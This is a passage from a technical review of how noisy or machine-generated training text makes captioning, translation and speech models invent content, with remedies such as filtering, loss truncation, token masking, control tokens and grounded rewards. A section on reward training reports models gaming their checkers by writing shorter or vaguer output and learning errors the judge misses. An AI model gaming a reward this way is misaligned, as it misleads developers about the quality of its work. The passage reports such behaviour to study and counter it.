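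Models also judge their own writing leniently. Gemini 3 Pro's score dropped to 54.2% on its own captions. Several models gave higher scores to sentences near the start of a caption, whether or not those sentences were correct. They were especially poor at spotting wrong counts and wrong directions, such as which way an animal is facing.

A weak judge can still be useful if the developer is willing to discard a lot of text. The open model Llama 4 had an AUROC of only 67.8% on GPT-4o's captions, but when the researchers kept only the 20% of sentences that it scored highest, the error rate among GPT-4o's sentences fell to 5.0%. However, this again means losing most of the text, and the sentences that pass a strict threshold may tend to be general opening sentences rather than specific details.

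Zhang and colleagues' figure of 77.9% is therefore probably too high, since GPT-4o will have missed some errors. They asked about one detail at a time, which may be easier than judging a whole sentence. But preference training can teach a captioner to make the mistakes its critic misses, so an independent human count would be more convincing.

Developers can also repair a caption instead of discarding it. *Entity-Faithful Repair of Synthetic Supervision for Zero-Shot Image Captioning* (2026) does this for training pairs with computer-generated images. The method finds the existing text most similar to the image and has a language model rewrite that text to fit. In the published examples, a captioner trained on the repaired pairs gets more colours, objects and relations right.

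### When the caption is the input

Text-to-image models train on the same kind of pairs, but with the caption as the input and the picture as the output. If a caption mentions a hat that isn't in the picture, a captioner learns to describe hats that aren't there, and an image generator learns that it can omit a hat mentioned in the prompt.

In *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2024) recaptioned 400,000 web images with two open models, LLaVA and Share-Captioner. GPT-4o listed the objects in each caption and checked whether they were in the image. About 17% of the objects LLaVA named were absent, as were 20% of those Share-Captioner named and 19% of those in the original web texts. But the generated captions named 6.5 objects on average and the web texts 2.1, so the generated captions averaged roughly one absent object each, compared with 0.4 for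 the web texts.

The team then fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on each set and gave each version 800 prompts that specified a colour, position, number or other feature. They used GPT-4o to check whether each picture matched its prompt.

| Training captions | Prompts followed |
|---|---|
| Original web text | 36.5% |
| LLaVA | 38.8% |
| Share-Captioner | 41.5% |
| LLaVA, suspect words given less weight | 40.3% |
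| Share-Captioner, suspect words given less weight | 43.0% |

Longer captions helped despite their errors, and Share-Captioner's helped more than LLaVA's even though their error rate was slightly higher. Giving less weight to words that looked invented added 1.5 points with both sets of captions, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But with LLaVA's captions, this weighting also lowered the share of pictures with the right number of objects from 21% to 12%. These results suggest that the remaining errors harm image generators somewhat, but less than too little description does.

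### Pseudo-labels for speech

*Distil-Whisper* (Gandhi, von Platen and Rush, 2023) used pseudo-labels to train a smaller, faster version of Whisper. The team used Whisper large-v2 to transcribe about 21,000 hours of speech from nine public datasets. All the clips already had transcripts, but Whisper's were more consistent in format. The team compared the old and new transcripts and discarded any clip where the word error rate between them was above a threshold.

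| Highest error rate allowed | Data discarded | Student's average word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| No effective limit | 0% | 13.4% |
| 80% | 6.2% | 12.1% |
| 20% | 24.2% | 11.7% |
| 10% | 45.4% | 11.4% |
| 5% | 60.3% | 11.4% |

Most of the improvement came from removing the worst 6% of clips, where the two transcripts had almost nothing in common. The team chose a 10% threshold.

The student kept Whisper's whole encoder, the part that processes the audio, but only two of the 32 decoder layers that write the text. It trained on two goals at once:

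loss = 0.8 · L_KL + L_PL

L_PL is the ordinary log loss on Whisper's transcript. L_KL is the KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's probabilities for every possible next token, so the student also learns which other tokens Whisper gave high probability.

On long recordings, the student added fewer words that weren't spoken than its teacher, Whisper (2.1% of the words spoken, compared with 3.3%), and repeated five-word sequences 22% less often. It misheard more words (5.3%, compared with 3.9%), so the total error rates were almost equal. Gandhi and colleagues didn't separate the effect of the filter from that of the smaller decoder, so either could explain the drop in added words.

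This filter needs an existing transcript for comparison. *uDistil-Whisper* (2024) develops filters that don't need one. It also describes earlier work in which a student model beat its Whisper teacher on average across Arabic dialects.

The recordings in NVIDIA's Granary dataset also lacked reliable transcripts. Koluguri and colleagues ran a voice activity detector on them, then used Whisper large-v3 to identify the language and transcribe the speech. They discarded transcripts that were in the wrong language, repeated themselves, contained implausibly long words or included a phrase from their lists of common hallucinations. They also removed clips with an unusually high or low number of characters per second. A clip with 20 seconds of audio and only "thank you" as its transcript would probably be removed. They kept 643,000 of the 1.06 million hours.

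A recogniser trained on 14,000 hours of English parliamentary speech from Granary had an average word error rate of 12.6% on the test sets of a public English leaderboard, compared with 12.7% for one trained on 23,500 hours of such speech from MOSEL, an earlier collection. Croatian showed a similar small gain with less data. MOSEL's transcripts also come from Whisper, so the comparison is evidence for Granary's processing and filters, but it doesn't show whether pseudo-labels are better than the subtitles they replaced.

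### Does a clean set hide the teacher's mistakes?

Zolkepli objects that such filters delete the evidence of Whisper's fault without correcting it. He argues that the student model inherits the fault because it trains on almost no clips whose correct transcript is empty.

He is right about the missing examples. Gandhi and colleagues used collections of transcribed speech, and Granary's detector passes on only the parts with a voice. Another NVIDIA team, Sekoyan, Koluguri and colleagues (2025), had the same concern. In *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3*, they put back 36,000 hours of the non-speech audio that Granary's process had removed, pairing each clip with an empty text to counter any habit of inventing text that their model might have picked up from Whisper's transcripts.

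It is less certain that students inherit the fault, because Zolkepli tested three Whisper models and two Malay versions but not Distil-Whisper. Distil-Whisper seems likely to inherit it, since it starts with layers copied from its teacher and could keep behaviors that appear in none of its training clips. A student that starts from other weights can learn Whisper's stock phrases only from transcripts that the filter misses. It might still invent text over music, since it wasn't trained on music, but there is no reason to expect the same phrases.

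Distil-Whisper's lower rate of added words doesn't settle the matter either, because the test recordings were meetings, podcasts and a television show, where people talk most of the time. Running Whisper large-v2 and Distil-Whisper on the same clips of music and silence would be a direct test. The fault isn't unique to Whisper. *Less is More* (2024) reports that before NVIDIA trained it to resist noise, an earlier Canary model wrote 96 characters per minute over audio without speech, compared with 115 for Whisper large-v3.

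### Irrelevant text and nearly correct text

Scraped text is often unrelated to its paired input or adds facts that only the writer knew, while generated text nearly always describes the right input but gets small details wrong. In *HalDec-Bench*, many captioners most often made errors in attributes such as colour and texture.

Alignment scores are a poor way to distinguish these. In Yu, Yang and colleagues' data, the generated captions had slightly higher CLIP similarity than the original web texts, although they mentioned more absent objects per caption. A filter based on CLIP would therefore tend to select the generated captions.

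Generated errors are also more predictable. *HalDec-Bench* paired sentences with random images and measured the probability Llama 4 assigned to each sentence. Incorrect sentences had higher probabilities than correct ones, which suggests that captioners often err by writing what is usually true. Yu, Yang and colleagues report a similar but weaker tendency for single words.

This could make a generated error more harmful than an unrelated alt text. Under greedy decoding, stray texts that are all different mostly don't affect a model's output, but the model can learn a mistake that recurs in the same situation. If a captioner adds a dining table to its captions whenever people are sitting down, a model trained on those captions can learn to do the same, much as Raunak and colleagues' translation model reused the few texts repeated in its training data.

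Whisper's subtitle credits are an exception, because Whisper generates them even though they have nothing to do with the audio. A phrase list can catch many of these credits, but not a pseudo-label with a misheard name or number, because it looks like any other transcript.

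## Can a model learn from noisy pairs without imitating the noise?

A model can avoid imitating some of the noise if its training procedure can identify suspect text. Several training objectives keep the noisy pairs but treat suspect text differently from the rest. They identify this text using the model's own loss, a separate detector or an alignment score, and most of their weaknesses come from errors in these signals.

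Suppose a photograph of a concert crowd has the alt text "Crowd at a concert in Los Angeles". The picture supports everything except the city. A partly trained captioner might give the words these invented probabilities, with "Los Angeles" counted as one token:

| Token | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 30% | 1.20 |
| at | 60% | 0.51 |
| a | 90% | 0.11 |
| concert | 70% | 0.36 |
| in | 20% | 1.61 |
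| Los Angeles | 2% | 3.91 |
| End of text | 80% | 0.22 |

The losses add up to 7.92, and "Los Angeles" accounts for about half. Ordinary training lowers the total largely by making that name more probable for pictures of concerts.

### Dropping the texts with the highest loss

Loss truncation, which Kang and Hashimoto introduced, skips the examples that the model finds hardest to predict:

loss = −log p(y | x) if this is below a cutoff q, and 0 otherwise

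The developer chooses the share c of examples to skip, and the procedure sets q to match. It first trains the model normally on all examples, because losses early in training are a poor guide to which texts are bad, and even a bad text can teach the model to write fluent sentences. It then keeps a record of the last 10,000 losses, resets the cutoff every 10,000 examples, and updates the model only on texts whose loss is below it. The concert caption has no effect on the model if the cutoff is 7, but if the cutoff is 8, the model learns the whole caption, including the city.

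The mathematical case for truncation starts from the fact that log loss has no upper limit, so a model can't afford to ignore any text in the data. Kang and Hashimoto would rather minimise the total variation distance (TV), which is 0 if the model's texts are indistinguishable from the data and 1 if the two never overlap. They prove that

TV² ≤ ½ KL(p_c ‖ p̂) + 2c + c²

where p̂ is the model and p_c is the data after removing a share c. Take a model that reproduces 90% of the data perfectly and never writes the other 10%. Its KL divergence from the full data is infinite, but its TV is only 0.1, and the formula with c = 0.1 guarantees that it is at most 0.46. The guarantee becomes empty once c exceeds about 0.41, because the right-hand side is then above 1. Their main experiment used c = 0.6, so its results have to stand without the theorem.

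In that experiment, the researchers trained a model to write Gigaword headlines. About 35% of the headlines contain facts missing from the article, so training that skips 60% of them must also skip many good ones. Crowd workers then rated how much of each headline's information appeared in the article. The new method scored 3.79, the journalists' own headlines 3.63, and an ordinary model with beam search 3.51. However, the new method combined truncation with a selection step, which sampled many headlines and picked one from the tenth with the lowest loss. The researchers did not report factual ratings for an ordinary model with the same selection step, so the effect of truncation alone is unclear.

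Truncation can discard good examples because anything unexpected has a high loss, including rare but correct words. Suppose another photograph shows a man with a theorbo, a large kind of lute, and is captioned "Man playing a theorbo". If the captioner gives "theorbo" a probability of 0.1%, that word alone has a loss of 6.9. The whole caption could easily reach 9.5, in which case any cutoff that removes the concert caption would remove this one too. Truncation is also more likely to remove long texts, since the losses of their words add up.

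In *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, Flores and Cohan (2024) tested the method on five sets of summaries and simplified texts. They counted an output as hallucinated if it contained a name, date, number or medical condition that the source did not. They also tried a variant that skips examples based only on the losses of these kinds of words.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Loss truncation | Truncation by names and numbers |
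|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane (medical summaries) | 69.3% | 42.7% | 20.6% |
| MedEasi (simplified medical text) | 35.7% | 4.6% | 7.0% |
| ASSET (simplified sentences) | 17.0% | 14.2% | 6.9% |
| CNN/DailyMail (news summaries) | 68.1% | 58.8% | 61.3% |
| XSum (news summaries) | 76.9% | 72.6% | 75.5% |

Truncation helped on every dataset, but only slightly on XSum, where most reference texts add details the input does not support. After one pass through the data, unsupported texts had a higher average loss than supported ones, but the two ranges overlapped too much for any cutoff to separate them. For names in XSum, the pattern was reversed, with an average loss of 1.35 for supported names and 0.95 for unsupported ones. This may be because the starting model had already been trained on XSum and had learned to predict the journalists' additions.

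The variant's success on Cochrane probably had a drawback. Its summaries overlapped less with the reference texts, with a ROUGE score of 21.8 compared with 37.6 for ordinary truncation, so it may have left out more. On CNN/DailyMail, deleting every reference sentence that contained an unsupported name or number worked far better than either kind of truncation and lowered the rate to 32.0%.

Truncation works worst on noise that repeats. Many Cochrane summaries include the phrase "The evidence is current to" and a date that the source lacks. Only the date is hard to predict, so the words before it add little to the loss. Truncation does even worse on the earlier example of 460 music clips. "Thanks for watching" is paired with 250 of them and has a loss of 0.61, compared with 2.04 for the 60 empty transcripts and 6.13 for each of the 150 stray lines. Skipping the third of the clips with the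 highest loss removes the stray lines and raises the phrase's share from 54% to 81%. Skipping the top 46% also removes the empty transcripts and leaves only the phrase.

*Error Norm Truncation* (2023) replaces the loss with the distance between the model's probabilities and a perfect prediction:

error norm = √( (1 − p(correct token))² + Σ p(other token)² )

If the captioner gives "Los Angeles" 2% and spreads the rest evenly over 49 other cities, the norm is 0.99. If it gives one other word 98%, the norm is 1.39, although the loss on "Los Angeles" is the same. The norm is therefore higher when the text conflicts with a confident prediction. In tests on translation from English into four languages, skipping sentences with a high norm gave better BLEU scores than skipping those with a high loss, whatever share was skipped. Skipping by norm should help with wrong or scrambled translations, but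 it would tend to keep the added city, because the model has no confident prediction for the text to contradict.

### Skipping single words

Dropping the whole concert caption also loses "Crowd at a concert", which is correct. Zhou, Neubig and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation*, skip only the words that a detector marks as unsupported:

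loss = −Σₜ mₜ · log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

where mₜ is 0 for a marked token and 1 for any other. If the detector marks only "Los Angeles", the loss on the concert caption falls from 7.92 to 4.01, and training no longer makes the city more probable.

Few texts had word-by-word labels, so Zhou and colleagues made their own training data for the detector. They removed random words from correct translations and had the language model BART fill the gaps without access to the source. This produced fluent sentences with some invented words. They labelled the words that differed from the original translation as unsupported, and trained a second model to predict those labels from the source and the altered sentence.

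The detector made many mistakes on translations that people had labelled. Its F1 score, which is high only if it finds most unsupported words and rarely marks supported ones, was 66% for one translation system and 42% for a stronger one.

They then tested masking on pseudo-labels. They used a teacher model trained on only 870 pairs of patent sentences to translate 2.9 million more from Chinese into English, and trained student models on its translations.

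| Model | BLEU | Words marked as unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 16.1 | 13.7% |
| Student trained on every word | 19.3 | 10.0% |
| Student with loss truncation | 19.9 | 8.3% |
| Student with token masking | 20.3 | 6.4% |

Masking did best on both measures. But the detector that chose the words to skip also produced the figures in the last column, so a student could improve its figure by avoiding only the kinds of invention that the detector recognises. The detector's estimates had closely tracked human counts for six other sets of output, but none of those came from a model trained using the detector. The gain in BLEU was measured without the detector, but it is only weak evidence about invention.

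Masking also helped with noisy web data. On crawled Sinhala–English pairs containing 10 million English words, ordinary training produced almost useless translations, with a BLEU score of 0.14, and masking raised the score to 5.18. For Nepali, translations got much worse with either method once the training set exceeded 2 million words. Zhou and colleagues suspect that many of the extra pairs were not in Nepali and English. Masking lets a model learn from the correct part of a partly mismatched pair, so it can't help if the whole pair is wrong.

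Even a perfect detector would not fully solve the problem in the concert example. If it marks only "Los Angeles", the model still learns to write "in" after "concert", and it may then add a city it learned from other captions. Nothing teaches it to stop after "concert". Deleting the marked words from the text would teach it to stop there in this case, but when Zhou and colleagues tried deletion, it worked less well than masking, probably because it left too many ungrammatical sentences.

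*Do I Really Know?* (2026) applies the idea to longer passages. It trains language models to check their own answers step by step. It excludes steps with hallucinated answers from the loss but keeps them in the context, so the model can learn to judge a wrong answer without learning to write it.

### Telling the model how noisy each text is

A model can also train on the unsupported words if it knows that they are unsupported. Filippova gave each training pair a control token for its level of noise, and always set the token to the cleanest level when the model was in use. The training loss becomes

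−log p(y | x, z)

where z is the control token. In terms of the mixture formula, z lets the model learn a different share of mismatched text for each level, instead of one average for all inputs that look alike.

To measure the noise, she compared two models with the same design. One sees the table of facts and the text so far, and the other sees only the text so far. If the model without the table predicts a word better, the table probably doesn't support that word. The noise score is the share of tokens that meet two conditions:

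noise(x, y) = (1/|y|) · (number of tokens where the informed model's first choice is wrong and the uninformed model gives yₜ a higher probability)

In the concert example, a text-only model might give "Los Angeles" a 4% probability after "concert in", because many captions mention the city. The captioner gives it only 2% and ranks another word higher, so the token counts as noise. If the captioner gives each of the other six tokens a higher probability than the text-only model does, the score is 1/7, or about 0.14.

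Filippova also tried a simpler score, the share of words in the text that are missing from the table. She sorted the pairs into five equal groups by each score and gave each group its own token. Human raters then judged sentences for 200 WikiBio tables.

| Training | Faithful | Faithful or mostly faithful | Table entries covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% | 67% | 4.5 |
| Control token from word overlap | 76% | 82% | 4.3 |
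| Control token from two models | 66% | 80% | 4.5 |

The token based on two models improved faithfulness without reducing the number of facts in each sentence. The overlap token improved faithfulness more but reduced coverage somewhat. The overlap score also penalises reasonable inferences. If a table lists only a man's football clubs and his years as a manager, "footballer" counts as unsupported under the overlap score but not under the two-model score.

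Training on only the cleanest fifth of the data worked much less well than using control tokens. The precision of the sentences, measured by PARENT, hardly rose (from 75.9 to 76.3), and their recall fell from 42.0 to 37.7. With control tokens, precision reached 78.5 to 79.5 and recall stayed above 40. The model evidently learned something useful from the noisier pairs too.

The two-model score would fail on predictable noise, just as truncation does. A recogniser that has learned to output "thanks for watching" when given music predicts the phrase better than a model that doesn't receive the audio. The phrase would therefore get a noise score of zero, and the recogniser would learn it as clean text. An alignment score from a separate model can avoid this, provided that model hasn't also learned to associate the phrase with music.

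*Noise-aware Learning from Web-crawled Image-Text Data for Image Captioning* bases its control token on CLIP similarity, which it divides into eight ranges of equal width. The researchers trained captioners on the 3.3 million pairs of Conceptual Captions and tested them on COCO without further training. The third method in the table multiplies each pair's loss by its CLIP similarity. The fourth, modelled on BLIP, replaces the captions of low-scoring pairs with generated ones.

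| Method | CIDEr on COCO |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.6 |
| Only pairs with CLIP similarity above 0.30 | 54.7 |
| Loss weighted by CLIP similarity | 50.9 |
| Low-scoring captions replaced | 55.1 |
| Control token, set to level 7 | 62.0 |

The control token's lead persisted on another web collection as the researchers enlarged it to 125 million pairs. The lead shrank after further training on COCO's own captions, with the control token scoring 129.1 and filtering 126.1.

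They also added noise by giving a growing share of the images captions from other, randomly chosen images. The captioner with ordinary training got much worse as that share rose. Filtering reduced the decline, and the control token reduced it further. The filtered model was held back by having fewer different pairs to learn from, not by a shorter training run, since all the models trained for the same number of steps.

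To test whether bad captions were memorised, the team trained the models for much longer than usual and counted how often the models reproduced a training caption exactly.

| Model | Poorly matched captions reproduced | Well-matched captions reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5,350 | 8,092 |
| Control token at level 3 | 10,527 | 225 |
| Control token at level 7 | 47 | 10,562 |

The model with control tokens had memorised the bad captions more thoroughly than the ordinary model, but it reproduced them only at the low levels. Setting the token to 3 still produces unsupported content.

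The highest level is not always the best. At level 8 the CIDEr score was 53.5, lower than the filtered model's, probably because very few training pairs had such high similarity. A developer therefore needs some trusted captions to choose the setting.

CLIP similarity is also poor at detecting small unsupported details. In Conceptual Captions, similarities ranged from about −0.04 to 0.48, so each of the eight levels is about 0.065 wide. If the concert caption scores 0.30 with the city and 0.32 without it, both versions get the same control token, and the captioner can still learn to name cities at that level. One published caption from level 7 describes a restaurant as "a nod to the late 19th century", which a photograph can hardly show. The study measured retrieval, CLIP similarity and overlap with human captions but didn't count invented details, so its evidence is strongest for captions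 that have little to do with the image.

### Learning to recognise a match

Contrastive training, the method behind CLIP, does not involve writing text. The model receives a batch of inputs and texts and learns to give each input a higher similarity to its own text than to the others:

loss = −log [ exp(s(x, y) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(x, yⱼ) / τ) ]

Here s is the cosine similarity, the sum covers every text in the batch, and τ is a small constant that magnifies differences. A second term trains the model in the reverse direction, to choose the right input for each text.

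Suppose the concert photograph has a similarity of 0.30 to its own caption, which names Los Angeles, 0.12 to "Dog on a beach" and 0.10 to "Free delivery on all orders". With τ = 0.01, its own caption gets almost 100% of the probability and the loss is almost zero, so the unsupported city makes no difference. If the batch also contained "Crowd at a concert in Chicago", with a similarity of 0.30, the loss would rise to 0.69, and training would move the photograph closer to the Los Angeles caption. Because the loss treats the paired text as correct, it can teach a model to guess the city.

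An image-text matching loss trains a classifier M, which looks at an image and a text together and gives the probability that they belong together:

loss = −log M(x, y) − log(1 − M(x, y′))

where y′ is a text from another pair. BLIP's filter learned in this way. If y′ is always about a different subject, M needs to learn only that the photograph shows a concert. A better lesson would contrast "Crowd at a concert" with the same caption plus a city, but ordinary web pairs do not come with such corrections.

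Neither loss changes the probability of the words a captioner writes. BLIP's captioner shares parts of its network with the matching model, so it may represent the image better, but it still learns to write by imitating reference texts. Matching losses affect the output directly only when developers use the trained scorer to filter the data, choose a control token or select among several outputs. For example, Dušek and colleagues' generator of restaurant descriptions made far fewer errors, mostly omissions, when it selected the candidate that best matched the facts. On *HalDec-Bench*, BLIP's matching model did little better than chance at detecting small errors in fluent captions.

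### Rewarding grounded output

The objectives so far all score texts that already exist. Reinforcement learning has the model write its own text ŷ, uses a checker to give it a reward R, and makes highly rewarded texts more probable. A common version maximises

average of R(x, ŷ) − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the model being trained, π₀ is a copy from before this training, and λ sets how far the two may drift apart. The reference text need not appear at all. If the captioner writes "Crowd at a concert in Los Angeles" and the checker objects to the city, training makes the whole caption less likely, compared with a version that stops at "concert".

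Preference training reaches a similar goal using pairs of better and worse texts. Banerjee and colleagues used it to suppress references to earlier scans in radiology reports, and Zhang and colleagues used it to improve a captioning model. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) applies it to translation. For the concert photograph, the caption without the city would be the better text and the caption with it the worse one.

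Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, used a simple checker, the list of objects that people had labelled in each COCO image. Their reward combines precision, the share of mentioned objects that are present, with recall, the share of present objects that the caption mentions:

R = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

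If the concert photograph contains people, phones, bottles and handbags, a caption that mentions only people has 100% precision but 25% recall, so its reward is 0.40. A caption that mentions all four and a chair that isn't there has 80% precision and 100% recall, so its reward is 0.89.

Training changed only a short prefix to the instructions of InstructBLIP, an existing captioner, and left the model itself unchanged. The share of long captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 59.1% to 17.8%, while object recall fell only slightly, from 71.3% to 70.2%. A reward for precision alone would have let the captioner score well by mentioning fewer objects. The combined reward also cut the share for a second captioner, LLaVA, from 62.7% to 22.2%.

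These are large improvements from one training run per model, but the reward and the COCO test use the same 80 kinds of object. The city in the concert caption is not one of them, so mentioning it would not change the reward. In one published example, the improved captioner no longer invents a snowboarder and spectators but still describes a "serene and focused atmosphere". The improvement was smaller, from 72.0% to 43.0%, in a separate test on Visual Genome that used a wider range of objects and a reward based on that dataset's labels.

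*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) uses a checker that can examine any kind of claim. Google's Gemini 3 Pro compares the model's caption with another caption of the same image, lists the differences, and looks at the image to decide which caption is wrong. One version of the reward is

R = 1 − (weighted errors in the model's caption) / (D · largest weight)

where D is the number of differences. Suppose the other caption mentions a red spotlight and no city. The concert caption then differs on two points. With weights of 1 for a minor error and 1.6 for a serious one, it gets a reward of 0.69 if Gemini objects only mildly to the missing spotlight. If Gemini also treats the city as a serious error, the reward falls to 0.19.

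The team trained a captioner with 32 billion parameters on 10,000 images, sampling eight captions for each. A second version of the reward also compares the model's errors with those in the other caption. Changing the weights in that version made the captioner either invent more details or leave more out.

| Weights for minor, medium and serious errors | Inventions per caption | Missing facts per caption |
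|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

None of these settings is best on both counts. A hospital might choose the last and a picture search service the first.

### How models exploit the checker

A model trained on a reward learns whatever behavior raises it, including behavior the developers didn't intend. The most common example is writing less. *ClaimDiff-RL* also tested a reward in which Gemini gave each caption a single overall score. The captions soon contained fewer invented details, but they became much shorter and left out more facts. When Gemini had no other caption for comparison, the average score on a separate test of detail dropped from 69.5 to 65.8. The reward that compared errors in two captions raised it to 71.5.

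Vague wording is another way to avoid errors. A captioner can write "possibly a guitar or a bass" and be hard to fault. *ClaimDiff-RL* tells the judge to count such hedging as an error when the image is clear, and also multiplies the reward by

exp(−c · max(0, n − n₀))

where n is the number of vague phrases, n₀ is an allowance that depends on the caption's length, and c sets the penalty. If the judge finds no differences between the two captions, the model gets a neutral reward instead of a perfect one, so that it gains nothing by saying too little to compare.

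Rewards for completeness can increase hallucination. *CCCaption* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning has made some captioners wordy and prone to severe hallucination. It uses separate rewards for completeness and correctness.

The checker may also be wrong, and training can teach the model to make errors that the checker misses. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained language models on medical and scientific questions, with another model checking each answer against a list of criteria. With the small model GPT-4o-mini as checker, the reward rose sharply, but scores from a panel of stronger judges rose much less and then stopped rising. With the larger GPT-OSS-120B, the reward and the panel's scores rose together. Even then, the panel disagreed with 15% to 28% of the checker's judgments that the model had newly satisfied a criterion.

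Gemini's role in *ClaimDiff-RL* raises this concern. It wrote the captions for the model's first stage of training and those used for comparison, assigned the rewards, and counted the errors in the final test. Three experts checked about 300 of its judgments and agreed with 87%. GPT-5.2's counts for the same captions correlated with Gemini's at 0.54 for inventions and 0.33 for missing facts. On *HalDec-Bench*, Gemini 3 Pro performed close to chance when it judged its own captions, so a model trained on Gemini's captions may make errors that Gemini overlooks. The final test also counts an added claim as an invention only if the image contradicts it. A picture of a crowd rarely contradicts "Los Angeles", so the test could miss the kind of detail that models learn to add from alt text.

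Rewarding only correct answers does not make a model rely on its sources. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) trained a medical question-answering model that consults documents. Rewarding only correct answers raised its correctness score by 0.60 but lowered its factual support score by 0.43. The overall score hid this decline by rising from 3.42 to 3.65. Adding a reward for agreement with the documents raised factual support from 2.82 to 4.55 with little effect on correctness. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) also found that small reasoning models' explanations became less faithful to the source, even when their answers were right. A model may answer correctly from memory, so checking only the answer doesn't show whether the model used the source.

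A remedy that works for one kind of input can be wrong for another. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an empty caption a precision of zero, so that a captioner can't earn credit by making no claims. That suits videos, which nearly always show something worth describing. A speech recogniser trained with the same rule would get zero precision for an empty transcript of music, even though that is the only correct output.

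## How is a model taught to output nothing when the input supports nothing?

A speech recogniser outputs nothing if the first token it writes is the end-of-text marker. Ordinary training discourages this. In every clip with speech the correct first token is a word, and raising that word's probability lowers the marker's. A model learns to stop at once only from clips with an empty transcript, for which the loss is

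−log p(end of text | x).

Clips without speech are scarce in collections already trimmed to keep only speech, so developers have to add them. NVIDIA did this for its Canary speech recognisers. According to *Less is More*, adding the clips lowered one model's output over audio without speech from 96 to 71 characters a minute. Some of the test recordings contained singing, so part of the remaining text may have been correct.

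### Why more silence in training can suppress speech

Bayes' rule separates the evidence in a clip from a model's general expectation. If π is the share of training clips without speech, the log odds that clip x has an empty transcript are

log [P(no speech | x) / P(speech | x)] = log [P(x | no speech) / P(x | speech)] + log [π / (1 − π)]

Only the first term on the right depends on the clip, so raising π from 10% to 50% adds 2.2 to the log odds of every clip, including those with faint speech.

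Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *The Null Token Knows*, tested this on six sizes of Whisper. They retrained only the weights that score the end-of-text marker, using mixes of 10% to 90% non-speech clips. The marker's lead over the best word rose by an average of 1.29 for each rise of 1 in the last term of the formula (95% interval 0.94 to 1.65). The effect varied a lot in size between models but was always in the predicted direction.

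Training on more empty transcripts can therefore make a model produce empty output more often, even if it gets no better at distinguishing speech from noise. Only a test on real speech can show whether it has learned to tell them apart.

### Training on clips without speech

In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) limited the damage by training only a small part of the model. Each layer of Whisper large-v3's decoder has 20 attention heads, units that determine which earlier tokens influence the next one. The team switched off the same-numbered head in every layer, one number at a time, and ran the model on 8,732 city noises of up to four seconds. Heads 1, 6 and 11 contributed most to the invented text. The team then trained only those three on 105 hours of noise and music paired with empty transcripts.

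| Version of large-v3 | Noises with any output | Word error rate, easier audiobooks | Word error rate, harder audiobooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.97% | 2.12% | 4.07% |
| Three heads switched off | 24.10% | 3.57% | 5.98% |
| Three heads trained, 3 passes | 69.79% | 2.16% | 4.08% |
| Three heads trained, 5 passes (Calm-Whisper) | 15.51% | 2.19% | 4.13% |
| Whole decoder trained, 3 passes | 0.01% | 100% | 100% |

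A recogniser that never writes anything has a word error rate of exactly 100%, so the model in the last row had probably stopped producing any text. Calm-Whisper lost less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. However, Wang and colleagues chose five passes based on results from the same city noises and easier audiobooks that they report, and they did not test speech that is harder to hear than an audiobook. When Borodin and colleagues applied the method to Whisper small, a smaller model, it wrote nothing over their test noises, but its word error rate on speech rose from 5.11% to 5.78%.

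The Malaysian developer Mesolitica used non-speech clips on a larger scale when it fine-tuned two versions of Whisper for Malay. Zolkepli tested both versions. He also built a test from 6,267 clips, in 83 languages, of synthetic voices speaking phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The model should transcribe the phrases in these clips because they are actually spoken.

| Test | Large-v3 | Turbo, a faster version | Malay model based on turbo | Malay model based on large-v2 |
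|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words over room noise | 61.9% | 59.5% | 16.7% | 35.7% |
| Words over music | 97.0% | 96.7% | 31.0% | 69.7% |
| Words over other sounds | 89.9% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 76.0% |
| Spoken phrases recovered | 69.8% | 68.0% | 41.1% | 31.3% |

The Malay turbo model was by far the least likely to output text, but it recovered only 41.1% of the spoken phrases. It also output nothing for 58.0% of clips in which a word or phrase is repeated a known number of times. Zolkepli concludes that it had learned a general tendency to output nothing instead of learning to detect silence.

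The table supports this only in part. About 92% of the phrase recordings are not in English, and both Malay models had become very bad at other languages, with character error rates above 100% in a typical language. The large-v2 model invented far more text than the turbo model and still recovered fewer phrases, so a tendency to output nothing can't explain its result. Some of the turbo model's losses probably also come from specialising in Malay.

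### Recording the invented phrases aloud

Zolkepli's remedy is to train on two kinds of clips. Some contain music and have an empty transcript. In others, a voice says a line like "thanks for watching" and the transcript includes it. A model that learns to suppress the phrase everywhere gets the second kind wrong, so it has to use the audio.

He took phrases that occurred at least twice in his collection of Whisper's hallucinations and used speech synthesisers to read them aloud. In each of his 33 pairs of models, one model trained on these recordings and the other did not. Each pair used a different combination of learning rate and trainable weights in large-v3. Each run used 16,000 clips, drawn from a pool that always included about 28,000 with an empty transcript and 8,300 with other speech.

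Adding the phrases reduced invented words over voice-free recordings in 31 of the 33 pairs and increased the share of spoken phrases recovered in 32. The median changes were a fall of 11.8 percentage points in inventions and a rise of 18.6 points in recovery. Most models trained without the phrases recovered fewer spoken phrases, with little reduction in inventions. Among those that kept their word error rate on English audiobooks at 4.0% or below, inventions fell only to between 80% and 98% of the clips, while recovery fell from the original model's 69.8% to between 54% and 60%.

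The next table shows the model that Zolkepli considers the best, beside its twin.

| Measure | Original large-v3 | Trained without spoken phrases | Trained with spoken phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words over room noise | 61.9% | Not given | 2.4% |
| Words over voice-free recordings | 99.9% | 15.0% | 47.8% |
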